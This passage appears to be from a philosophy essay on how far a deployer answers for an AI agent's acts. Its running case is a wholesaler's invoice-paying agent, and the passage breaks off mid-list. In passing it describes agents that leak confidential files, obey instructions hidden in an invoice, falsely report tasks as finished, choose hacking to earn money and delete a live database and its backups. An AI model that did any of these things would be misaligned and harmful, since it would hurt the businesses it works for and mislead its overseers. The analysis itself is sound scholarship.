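Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the view, influential in the philosophy of mind, that human thinking extends beyond the brain into the tools people use. If an autonomous system is part of the mechanism through which people act, then Fischer and Ravizza's test for a single mind can be applied to the whole arrangement of people, software and interfaces. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this to give an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people wanted a standard that a soldier would not meet just by pressing a button whenever a light came on.

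Their version of reasons-responsiveness is the *tracking condition*, which requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software, models or devices lie between a person and the final effects. They turn ownership into a separate *tracing condition*, which concerns whether some person understands the system and can answer for it.

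The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On that theory, someone who knows that it is raining would believe it if it were raining and would not believe it if it were not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to track both the facts and people's reasons in this way. A weapon, for example, must detect whether there are children at a target and change what it does if its users' reasons change.

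A system can get the right answers without tracking what makes them right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, apparently without fail. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The wholesaler's agent could have the same defect. Suppose it stops every duplicate invoice in a trial, but each duplicate has the same number as the original. If a supplier's new accounting software then sends an old invoice again under a new number, the agent pays it, because it was tracking the number and not the debt.

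A probabilistic system can satisfy the condition if it responds reliably enough for its purpose, and people have to decide how reliable is enough. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" add a burden of proof, so a wholesaler with no evidence that its agent tracks the wholesaler's reasons does not yet meet the condition, even if the agent does track them.

For a deployer, the condition is also too broad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven specify only that the reasons must be human. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its deployer's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. An agent that refuses a payment because of its provider's rules could then be under human control without being under the wholesaler's. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may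 pursue bad goals. For tracking to serve as an account of the *deployer's* control, the agent must respond to the reasons behind the task that the deployer gave it.

### Proximal and distal reasons

Most actions have more than one reason. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes an example from Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio in which a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She also wants to go home, get to bed early, and do well at work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place such reasons on a scale from *proximal* to *distal*. Proximal reasons, like the intention to leave the motorway, tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action. Distal reasons are the wider plans, values and duties behind it.

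Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main case is the dual-mode car, which can drive itself but also lets a person take over. Such a car responds very well to proximal reasons, since it brakes when the driver presses the pedal. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a large white truck for a piece of sky. The car would have slowed down if he had braked in time. But he also had a distal reason, to arrive safely, and the car did not act on it when he did nothing. A car that detected that its driver was not reacting, and gradually came to a stop, would have tracked his reasons better while requiring less input from him. They therefore hold that more autonomy for the machine is compatible with human control.

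Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose. The system responds to a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal reason that passes this test. In their example, Lucy decides to drive the last part of the way home herself, and the car lets her. A few minutes later, the car detects an obstruction and takes back control because Lucy is not slowing down.

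The invoice agent can fail in the same way as the car in the crash, but less visibly. Suppose the account holds €180,000 after the larger payments, and €60,000 in wages must go out at six in the morning. The agent has 300 small invoices to settle, worth €140,000. All of them are genuine, and none is due before the end of the month. The agent pays them all, which leaves €40,000, and the wholesaler can't pay its staff. The wholesaler's proximal reason, to settle valid invoices, supports each payment. Its distal reason for using the agent, to keep the business running, counts heavily against making all of them that night.

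An agent that followed the rule would stop after 257 payments because, at an average of about €467 per invoice, the 258th would leave too little for the wages. To do this, the agent has to know about the wages and keep a running total, since the 258th invoice is as valid as the first. An auditor who checked a sample of the payments the next day would approve all of them.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, the system includes the people who set the agent up and decided what it could see. If nobody told the agent about the wages, that larger system failed to track the wholesaler's reasons, even though it seems harsh to say that the agent itself failed.

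### Blindness to a single reason

Todd and Tognazzini argue that someone can have guidance control, as Fischer and Ravizza define it, without being responsible. Their example is Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, not yours. His mechanism is receptive in nearly every other case, and it is also reactive, so he has guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

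Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony lacks guidance control because his pattern of recognizing reasons is not understandable. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he clearly sees that her pain is a reason not to.

Todd and Tognazzini consider several repairs. Fischer and Ravizza could treat receptivity as they treat reactivity and claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise every reason, but this would make local blindness impossible, which is hard to believe. A more modest claim is that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This is plausible for people. If a friend sees why he should have kept a promise to Jim, but says he can't see why he should have kept one to Jill, he is probably being obstinate. But Tony might be blind to a whole type of reason, such as everyone's pain.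 Todd and Tognazzini therefore prefer to require a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the person recognises it.

Tony is far-fetched as a human but not as an AI agent. The wholesaler's agent might catch duplicates from every supplier except one, whose invoices list several orders on a page. Nothing guarantees that a trained model treats like cases alike, so the argument about Jim and Jill is weak here. Todd and Tognazzini's extra condition would also need to be stricter for AI. Agents vary from run to run, and an agent that recognised the duplicate once in a thousand runs would satisfy the condition as it stands. If the agent has to recognise it on nearly every run, the reasons-responsive account comes close to Himmelreich's requirement that an order work in all relevantly similar situations.

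Another difficulty is deciding which patterns count as "understandable". *Reasons-responsiveness and ownership-of-agency*, a review of Fischer and Ravizza's book, argues that they say too little about value and practical reason to deal with "strange preference patterns". The ticket buyer's pattern is strange on any view, but an agent that pays small suppliers early and large ones late may look sensible or perverse, depending on what one thinks a wholesaler should care about.

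Tony's blindness excuses Tony, but if an agent's blindness excused its deployer, a wholesaler would be less responsible the worse its agent was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can avoid this result because they give people who use a system a duty to check that it will let them do what they ought to do. But that duty concerns an earlier decision, so tracking alone does not explain why the wholesaler is responsible.

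### Can an AI agent be the deployer's own mechanism?

The wholesaler seems able to take responsibility for its agent much as the coin-tosser does for the coin. The wholesaler knows that switching the agent on moves money. It can accept that suppliers will hold it to account for the result, and it can have good evidence for both beliefs.

But a person takes responsibility for a particular *kind* of mechanism, and it is unclear when two versions of an agent are of the same kind. Suppose the provider replaces the underlying model one night without telling its customers. The product's name and the wholesaler's settings stay the same, but the agent now weighs things differently. Fischer relies on our intuitions about clear cases of "same" and "different" mechanisms, and this is not a clear case. If the updated agent is a different kind of mechanism, the wholesaler arguably did not own what ran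 that night, and would own it only after learning of the change and leaving the agent on.

Secret manipulation is easier to classify. If a fraudster hides text in an invoice and the agent treats that text as an instruction, the resulting payment resembles an act under hypnosis. The provider's training also shapes the agent from outside, but the wholesaler knows about the training and chose the agent anyway.

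A deployer might try to avoid responsibility by refusing to take it. Mele's character Phil is a normal adult, except that a philosopher has convinced him that he is not a fair target for praise or blame. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Phil therefore does not own his mechanism and is not responsible. A company that sincerely believed that only the provider could be at fault would also be exempt. Fischer is willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets, so that they need only see, on good evidence, that their choices have effects in the world. This version fits the case of deployers better, because a wholesaler can hardly deny knowing that its agent pays people.

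Russell (2004) raises a deeper objection to ownership in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*. Fischer and Ravizza say that the beliefs involved in taking responsibility must arise in an "appropriate" way, but they do not analyse what makes a history appropriate. Russell thinks manipulation worries people because its victims have no control over how they came by their dispositions. But ordinary people have no ultimate control over this either. Russell argues that appealing to history is irrelevant unless an appropriate history gives people control over their dispositions.

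Fischer could reply that his theory aims to fit the clear cases, and that moral responsibility is, as he puts it, "messy around the edges". Russell's objection is harder to use in a deployer's defence, because the wholesaler chose its agent, could test it, and can replace it, and people can do none of these things with their own upbringing. Russell might answer that the managers who chose the agent did not choose their own characters. That is true, but it casts doubt on everyone's responsibility, so it gives deployers no special excuse.

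Russell also argues that responding to moral reasons takes more than intellect. He compares Jill, who can identify dangers but has never felt fear, with Jack, who can recognise and follow moral norms but has no moral feelings, such as guilt or resentment. Danger does not stand out for Jill as it does for others. Russell thinks that Jack's grasp of moral considerations is shallow and his motivation to act on them limited, and that Jack is therefore not fully responsible.

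If AI agents have no moral feelings, they are at best in Jack's position. The wholesaler can reply that it needs its agent to follow reasons, not to be a responsible party itself, and that the system also includes people who do have moral feelings. This reply works well where the relevant norms are explicit. It is weaker when the agent is processing invoices overnight with no person involved, and a supplier has written on one that it will have to close unless it is paid this week. A clerk would probably pause at that sentence, but the agent may process it like any other text.

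### The reasons a deployer has and the reasons it ought to have

"The wholesaler's reasons" could mean its motivating reasons or its normative reasons. A *motivating* reason is one for which someone acts, which many philosophers take to be a belief combined with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. In an example from Veluwenkamp, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Similarly, if the wholesaler believes that 40 crates arrived when only 30 did, its motivating reasons favour paying the full invoice but its normative reasons do not.

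Much of the literature on meaningful human control describes tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to explain why people with an addiction or under hypnosis lack control. Such people act on beliefs and desires, but they can't respond to the good reasons for acting otherwise. If tracking gets its plausibility from these theories, it too must be about normative reasons.

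Kozlovski thinks that tracking only normative reasons would sometimes be wrong. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The addict's reasons are terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. A deployer would similarly object to an agent that declined to pay for a foolish but lawful purchase. One remedy Kozlovski discusses is to fix in advance which moral considerations a system should take into account. The car would stay off people's lawns but not assess its passenger's destination. The wholesaler's agent could likewise check whether an invoice is genuine without judging whether the wholesaler should have ordered the goods.

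The normative reading also makes it harder to tell whose control it is. Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

The account is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. A reason is *agent-neutral* if it does not depend on who has it. If I have a reason to visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If the reason is only that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and visiting anyone else who would become equally happy would be just as good. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

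Suppose the agent withholds a payment because the invoice is fraudulent and paying it would do harm. If that reason is agent-neutral, it is as much the bank's or the provider's reason as the wholesaler's, so the agent's response to it, though a response to a good reason, does not show that the wholesaler is in control. Part of this problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism, because many other moral theories also treat a large share of our reasons as agent-neutral.

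Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, perhaps by pointing to reasons that come with a deployer's role, but this commits them to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, and to keep tracking as a standard for how a system should behave. This is consistent, but tracking would then no longer show that the owner of the agent that misreads blurred scans has more control than the owner of the one that ignores instructions, even though the first owner has the better agent.

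### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski raises a problem that remains whichever kind of reason a system tracks. Sometimes the reasons for two options don't make either one better or make them equally good, which he calls *reasons underdetermination*. In an example from Joseph Raz, a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be odd to conclude that they have exactly the same value and that she might as well pick at random.

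The wholesaler's agent could face such a choice if it can make only one more payment before the wages go out. One invoice is from a supplier that has given the wholesaler good terms for twenty years, and the other is from a small new firm that will struggle if it has to wait. The wholesaler has good reasons to pay each of them first. If the options were exactly equal, a €5 discount from either supplier would decide which to pay, but it does not seem to. An agent that tracks the wholesaler's reasons could therefore make either payment, so two agents that both satisfy the tracking condition could treat the same suppliers quite differently.

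Ranking reasons from proximal to distal would produce an answer if each reason had a numerical score. Kozlovski objects that such scoring may invent a unit of measurement. He imagines an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. The officer could negotiate or punish, and would have to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to think the officer could calculate the ideal response by giving each consideration a precise weight.

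He describes two methods that might help, though he leaves open whether they would work for AI systems. *Precisification* means choosing one of several acceptable ways to make a vague standard more exact. The wholesaler could decide, for instance, that an "important" supplier is one from which it buys more than €50,000 of goods a year. The other method comes from Ruth Chang, who thinks that when options are "on a par", a person can commit to one and so create a new reason to choose it. Some theorists would instead have AI systems make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski points out that this could make a system much less useful if the cases are common.

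Commitment seems the most promising for a deployer, and it also helps a little with Veluwenkamp's problem. If the wholesaler commits to paying small suppliers first, its agent has a further reason to track, one that belongs to the wholesaler and not to the bank or the provider. But a wholesaler cannot foresee every choice. Where it has made no commitment, the agent will still pay someone, perhaps because of a tendency from its training or because one invoice was higher in the queue. The agent would not have acted against the wholesaler's reasons, but the wholesaler would not have made the choice either.

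## The tracing account: control through earlier decisions

The tracing account bases responsibility on earlier decisions. When the agent chooses which of two suppliers to pay first without any instruction about the order, the wholesaler has not made that choice, but it did decide to switch the agent on without such an instruction.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, fill in the example of the drunk driver. Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home with very slow reflexes and runs over a pedestrian. At that moment he can't help it. If he is drunk enough, he can't recognise reasons or act on them either, so he lacks guidance control. He is responsible all the same, because he could have helped getting drunk. A claim of this kind has four parts:

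1. The person did not control the outcome when it happened.
2. The person did control an earlier choice.
3. The earlier choice led to the outcome.
4. At the time of the earlier choice, the person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome.

A driver may have an excuse if the second or fourth part is missing. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (Agule, 2016) gives an example of each. In the film *North by Northwest*, Roger Thornhill drives drunk because his enemies have forced bourbon on him to stage an accident, so he made no earlier choice to which his drunk driving can be traced. The Supreme Court of Minnesota ruled that a hit-and-run driver could escape responsibility if his prescribed medicine had made him temporarily insane and he had no good reason to expect this.

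The duplicate €480 payment easily fits the first three parts. The earlier choice was to set the €500 limit and turn the agent on. The fourth part is harder to fit, because the wholesaler did not foresee that this invoice would cause trouble.

### What the earlier person could foresee

Manuel Vargas (2005) argues that the fourth part often fails even when people seem responsible. His main example is Jeff, a middle-aged manager who is rude and inconsiderate without thinking about it. When his superiors tell him to lay off some long-serving employees, he does so in a degrading way. At 15, Jeff had decided that girls only noticed boys who behaved like jerks, so he set out to behave like one, and before the school year ended he had become one.

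Vargas expects us to agree that Jeff is responsible for how he treats the employees. But Jeff's character is now so fixed that he supposedly does not control his rudeness, and at 15 he could not have foreseen the layoffs. If all this is right, tracing cannot explain why Jeff is responsible. Philosophers would have to revise tracing, relax the foresight requirement, or accept that people are responsible for much less than they think.

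Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacks control, since people usually assume that even a hardened jerk could behave better. Their main reply, though, is that Vargas describes the outcome too narrowly. They compare three descriptions:

- Jeff fires these particular employees, on this day and in this manner.
- Jeff's character leads him to fire some employees despicably, at some company, at some point.
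- Jeff's character leads him to treat some people badly at some point.

At 15, Jeff could not have foreseen the first, but he could have foreseen the third, and Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough. Vargas suggests changing the story so that young Jeff thinks he is becoming cool, not a jerk. They reply that this makes little difference, because he should still have expected that he might treat people badly.

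Two of Vargas's other cases are closer to a deployer's situation. Ruben, excited after a football game and a few beers, throws his young niece in the air as he always does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini say it is enough that he could have foreseen that he *might* drop her, even if he could not have foreseen that he *would* this time. Paulina freezes in fear when an alligator approaches her son in a Florida park. Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that she is responsible at all, but if she is, they would trace it to her failure to find out about Florida's wildlife before the trip. A wholesaler that never asked whether its agent checks for duplicates also failed to find something out beforehand, but it has a much weaker excuse than Paulina for what followed.

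Deployers also get more chances to reconsider than Jeff did. Jeff made one decision as a teenager and never revisited it, whereas the wholesaler decides every evening whether to leave the agent on. After 30 nights the agent has made 9,000 unreviewed payments, and if 1% are wrong, the log contains about 90 mistakes. A wholesaler that reads the log can foresee mistakes on the 31st night that it could not have foreseen on the first, and one that doesn't read it is responsible for not knowing about them.

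### This payment, a wrong payment, or some failure

A deployer's responsibility can depend on how broadly we describe what went wrong. The wholesaler could not have foreseen that its agent would pay this €480 invoice twice tonight. It could perhaps have foreseen that the agent would pay some invoice twice, and certainly that it would make some wrong payment or that something would go wrong.

Fischer and Tognazzini give no general rule for choosing among such descriptions. Hardly any deployer is responsible if it has to foresee the exact payment. But everyone knows that software fails, so if a deployer only has to foresee that something will go wrong, every deployer is responsible for everything its agent does.

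A sensible middle course is to ask whether the description would have given the deployer a reason to take some precaution against the harm that occurred. "The agent may pay an invoice twice" is a reason to add a check for duplicates, and "the agent may make a wrong payment" is a reason to lower the limit. "Something may go wrong" is hardly a reason to take any particular precaution. This test also gives Fischer and Tognazzini's verdicts on Jeff and Ruben. Knowing that he would treat people badly was reason enough for Jeff not to become a jerk, and knowing that he might drop his niece was reason enough for Ruben to keep her on the ground.

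The test is harder to apply when an agent does something outside its job. For example, the agent might be unable to match an invoice to an order, email the supplier to ask which order it belongs to, and attach a rival supplier's confidential price list. Nobody at the wholesaler had thought invoice software might leak information, and the leak isn't "a wrong payment", because no money moved. But the wholesaler had given the agent both the price lists and an email account. The wholesaler could easily have foreseen that an agent with access to both might send the wrong file. What a deployer can foresee therefore depends on the agent's access as well as its intended task.

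Whether a failure was foreseeable also depends on what others have already reported. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make live agents fail and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents disclosed sensitive information, and some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. A company that deploys an agent after such a study is published has a weaker case for calling these failures unforeseeable.

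### How likely and how serious

Foreseeing that something *might* happen can't always be enough, because almost any action might lead to almost anything. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, tries to specify how much foresight tracing requires. Under his condition for tracing cases, the person must have reasonably believed that the earlier choice might lead to the later act and that the later act was wrong, or be at fault for not believing these things. The person doesn't need to have these beliefs in mind at the time. A husband who hurriedly lies to his wife can't excuse himself by saying he didn't stop to think that lying is wrong.

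Timpe holds that "might" depends on both how likely the outcome is and how serious it is. He compares two equally skilled jugglers in a busy train station. One juggles expensive watches borrowed from passers-by, and the other juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but the second juggler has to take that possibility much more seriously.

Timpe describes this as a matter of expected value. For the wholesaler, a 1% chance of paying a €480 invoice twice has an expected cost of 0.01 × €480 = €4.80. A 1 in 10,000 chance of sending €150,000 to fraudsters has an expected cost of 0.0001 × €150,000 = €15. The wholesaler should therefore give more thought to the fraud, although it is a hundred times less likely. Timpe does not say how high the expected cost must be before a person has to consider the risk, and he admits that this part of his condition is vague.

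His condition also relies on a distinction between ignorance that is someone's fault and ignorance that isn't, which could make it circular. We would naturally explain why a person is at fault for not knowing something by saying that they failed to find out earlier, but that is itself a tracing claim. To avoid this problem, Timpe suggests, without fully defending the idea, that a person is at fault if most people in relevantly similar circumstances would have known.

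That standard could be too lenient on deployers while agents are new. If most wholesalers start using invoice agents without testing them, most will not know how the agents handle duplicates, so by that standard none would be at fault for not knowing. The counterfactual account had the same problem with what is "normal", and we can respond in the same way, by asking what a wholesaler *ought* to find out before it lets software spend its money.

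Timpe adds, following Thomas Aquinas, that ignorance is no excuse if the person would have done the same thing knowingly. In his example, a man who plans to murder his enemy goes out to practise archery, shoots at what he takes for a deer, and kills the enemy, who was hiking nearby. Timpe holds him responsible because he would have shot even if he had known. This is debatable, since the killing was an accident, but the principle works well for some deployers. If a wholesaler skipped the test for duplicates and would have gone ahead whatever the result, not knowing the result is no excuse.

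### Whether tracing is needed at all

Some philosophers think we don't need tracing even for drunk drivers. Matt King, one of several critics Agule discusses, points out that drinking so much is usually reckless or negligent in itself. People are ordinarily responsible for reckless and negligent acts and for their foreseeable consequences. So Dan is to blame for getting drunk, and the pedestrian's death is a consequence of it.

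Agule argues that tracing also gives wrong verdicts. It makes Dan responsible for his driving as an act in its own right, rather than treating it only as a consequence of his drinking. Agule thinks this matters because responsibility for a wrongful act is enough to make someone blameworthy, whereas a bad consequence can only add to blame they already deserve. For example, a surgeon who competently performs a risky operation that the patient needed is not to blame if the patient dies.

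Agule's test case is a patient who wakes from a necessary operation, still heavily drugged, and insults the nurses. The patient agreed to the anaesthetic and knew there was a good chance of behaving badly afterwards. The case has all four parts of a tracing claim, so tracing implies that the patient is to blame for the insults. Agule thinks this is wrong because the patient had no fair opportunity to avoid the risk. He calls such examples "Odysseus cases", after the hero who had his men tie him to the mast so he could safely hear the Sirens.

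Defenders of tracing could limit it to people who were at fault for losing control. Agule replies that tracing would then add nothing, because we can already blame those people for the earlier fault and its consequences. Someone might object that we punish drunk drivers who kill far more severely than drunks who go home to bed, which suggests that the punishment is for the driving, not the drinking. Agule answers that a serious harm may increase the blame a reckless person deserves, and that perhaps we should blame people more than we do for getting that drunk.

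A responsible deployer has more in common with the patient than with Dan. Suppose the wholesaler tests its agent on several thousand old invoices, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did, and sets a cautious limit. One night the agent makes a wrong payment of a kind that sometimes came up in the trial. If tracing made that payment the wholesaler's own wrongful act, the wholesaler would be to blame for choosing the safer method. On Agule's view, the wholesaler is to blame only if it was reckless or negligent in how it chose, set up or supervised the agent.

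Agule's view also fits deployers for a simpler reason. Dan drives the car himself, whereas the wholesaler's agent makes the payment. Unless the agent's workings count as the wholesaler's own, the payment is a consequence of the wholesaler's actions rather than one of them. Agule is willing to keep tracing as a reminder that the consequences of our actions can include further actions, and deployers need it only for that purpose.

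### The tracing condition of meaningful human control

The *tracing condition* of meaningful human control requires that someone involved in designing or operating the system understand it and be able to answer for it. One can check this before anything has gone wrong. Despite the shared name, the condition differs from a philosophical tracing claim, which connects a particular harm to a particular earlier choice.

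A case can meet either requirement without the other. If the wholesaler's finance manager turns on the agent without reading anything about it, and nobody else involved understands it, the tracing condition fails, but we can still trace a duplicate payment to the manager's carelessness, much as Fischer and Tognazzini would trace Paulina's failure to save her son. A company may also employ an engineer who understands the agent thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it, and the agent may still cause a harm that nobody could have foreseen. The tracing condition then holds, but we can't trace the harm to any earlier choice.

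The tracing condition is useful to deployers because meeting it requires them to find a suitable person in advance. But meeting it does not show that the deployer has control, since the person who understands the system might work for the provider. A wholesaler that relies on the provider's engineers may satisfy the condition even if none of its own staff can explain a payment.

### Owing an answer without being to blame

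Sometimes a deployer does everything it should and its agent still harms someone, for example when a fraudster's forged bank details get past every reasonable check. The supplier is still without its money, but on Agule's view the wholesaler is not to blame, because it was neither reckless nor negligent. Fischer and Tognazzini would probably agree. They argue that if a woman who forgot a close friend's birthday had put it in her calendar, set a reminder and stuck a note on her mirror, the friend could no longer hold her responsible for forgetting.

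Kiener thinks the wholesaler still owes the supplier an answer, because it had an obligation to guard against this kind of harm. He first set out this view in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), using Williams's example of the lorry driver. Answerability is "strict" here because a person must answer even if they fully met the obligation. This differs from strict liability in law, under which a company may have to pay or face punishment however careful it was. A strictly answerable company has to show that it took proper care, and it can escape blame by doing so.

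Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it favours. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach, but couldn't, still has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver tried to avoid hitting anyone but failed through bad luck, so the next best thing for him includes explaining to the parents what happened and assuring them that he took care. The answer can be short, and sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough.

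David Shoemaker disagrees. On his view, a person is answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver has no reason to change how he makes decisions. Shoemaker also objects that people can be answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had no such opportunity because he could not have foreseen the accident.

Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity to respond to reasons. One is the chance to notice a reason and respond to it when acting, which the driver lacked. The other is the earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm, since taking precautions is also a way of responding to the reasons against it. Anyone obliged to guard against a type of harm has this second chance. The wholesaler could not have spotted the forged details that night, but it had a chance to guard against fraud when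 it set up the agent.

This answers the objection about opportunity, but it does not fully answer Shoemaker's view. Shoemaker could say that the driver used his earlier opportunity perfectly, so he showed good judgment and still has nothing to answer for. Kiener then has to rely on the claim that it would be disrespectful for the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. That claim is plausible for deployers too. A supplier would reasonably resent a wholesaler that refused to discuss a missing payment because its software had handled it.

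Baum and colleagues apply strict answerability to agents using the example of a researcher whose agent handles her correspondence. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. A neglected student can demand an answer, even if the researcher can't reconstruct what the agent weighed. She may *justify* the pattern by showing that her instructions were right and the other commitments more urgent. Or she may *excuse* it by admitting that the instructions were inadequate but arguing that she could not reasonably have known this. If she can do neither, she may be to blame.

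In this respect, strict answerability is like tracing with a very broad description of the outcome and a milder result. To be answerable, the deployer needs only an obligation to guard against a *type* of harm, and it then owes an explanation. The view does not settle who must compensate the supplier. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to a single person who supervises the agent, and say it would need further work to cover institutions. A wholesaler would have to decide which employee gives the explanation.

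### How people assign causation

Non-philosophers often judge an AI system more harshly than the person who set it to work. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to hacking bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

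In the first experiment, 50 participants read that a user asked an AI system to make money and that the system chose to do so by hacking. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. The AI also averaged higher than the user for blame (78 to 45) and foreseeability (68 to 38).

The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What happens in the story | Causation: user | Causation: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
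|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The second row is closest to a deployer's position, since the user gives the machine an innocent goal and leaves the method to it. Participants rated the user near the middle of the scale, so they treated the user as more than a bystander. But they rated the user almost the same when the AI had also chosen the goal. This is surprising if people judge by tracing, because someone who asks a machine for money has more reason to foresee trouble than someone whose machine starts pursuing money by itself. The average foreseeability ratings for the user were also nearly the same, at 42 and 41.

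The third experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the accounts, participants rated the person above 90 for causation and the AI below 30. A user who told an AI to hack was rated 82, but an AI that gave a person the same instruction was rated about 56. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants see AI systems as less autonomous than people, and so hold a person who directs an AI more responsible than an AI that directs a person.

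The last two experiments, with another 160 recruits each, added a third party. In one, the developer either ignored a safety test that had revealed the danger or never ran the test. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause, and their ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had only asked for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the other experiment, the AI combined a language model that made the plan with a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's average rating was 25 for causation and 28 for blame, compared with 51 and 50 when the AI was a single system.

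This doesn't fit Kiener's view that each person can be fully responsible however many others contributed. Participants could have given everyone a high score, but they seem to have partly divided responsibility among the contributors, even though the user did the same thing in both versions. Tracing could also explain this. The user's average score for foreseeability fell too, from 42 to 18, and participants may have thought a system with more parts was harder to predict. Either way, a deployer could look less responsible just by describing its software in more detail. However, the user in these stories makes a single request and does not choose the AI's access or spending limits. People might judge a business more severely if it had made those choices.

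## Choosing where the agent works and what it can reach

Deployers usually choose what their agents can access. Before the wholesaler's agent pays its first invoice, someone has decided which files it can open, which bank login it uses and whether it can send email. These decisions limit what the agent can do, but it is less clear whether they also give the wholesaler control over what it does within those limits.

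### The parts of a deployment context

A deployment context includes the agent's task, the environment it runs in, the data it can read, the tools and credentials it can use, the people its mistakes can affect, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves to a computer system that its holder may do certain things. Some choices about the deployment context make an outcome impossible, while others only make it less likely.

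| Part | A choice that removes an outcome | A choice that makes an outcome less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Task | None on its own | Telling the agent only to settle invoices |
| Environment | Trying the agent on a copy of the accounts with no link to the bank | Trying it on the real accounts at a quiet time of the month |
| Data | Keeping price lists where the agent cannot open them | Telling the agent that price lists are confidential |
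| Tools and credentials | A bank login that can pay only listed suppliers | A full bank login, with an instruction to pay only listed suppliers |
| Affected people | Leaving the most vulnerable suppliers' invoices to a clerk | Telling the agent to take extra care with those suppliers |
| Reversibility | A bank that lets the wholesaler cancel any payment until morning | Telling the agent to avoid actions that nobody can undo |

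The choices in the middle column work because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the bank login can pay only listed suppliers, the agent can't pay anyone else, even if it misreads an invoice. The task has no entry in that column because a task is an instruction, and telling an agent to settle invoices doesn't stop it from doing other things its tools allow.

This difference matters more the longer an agent runs. Suppose an agent with access to email and price lists has a 1% chance each night of sending a price list to the wrong person. Over 300 nights, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. If a clear instruction reduces the nightly chance to 0.01%, the 300-night chance falls to about 3%. Moving the price lists out of the agent's reach reduces the chance to zero, even if the wholesaler has misjudged how well the agent follows instructions.

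Giving an agent as little access as possible isn't always safer. An agent without email can't ask a supplier about an unclear invoice, and an agent that can't see the payroll may spend money needed for wages. Making actions reversible also has limits. Being able to cancel payments until morning prevents a permanent loss only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it doesn't help if the agent leaks a price list.

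By Himmelreich's strict definition, a deployer that can remove an outcome controls whether that outcome is possible. But removing an outcome requires closing every route to it, including routes the deployer doesn't know about.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

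The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's *staging* environment, where developers test changes before making them in *production*, the live system that customers use. According to Crane, the agent then did the following:

1. It ran into a credential that did not match.
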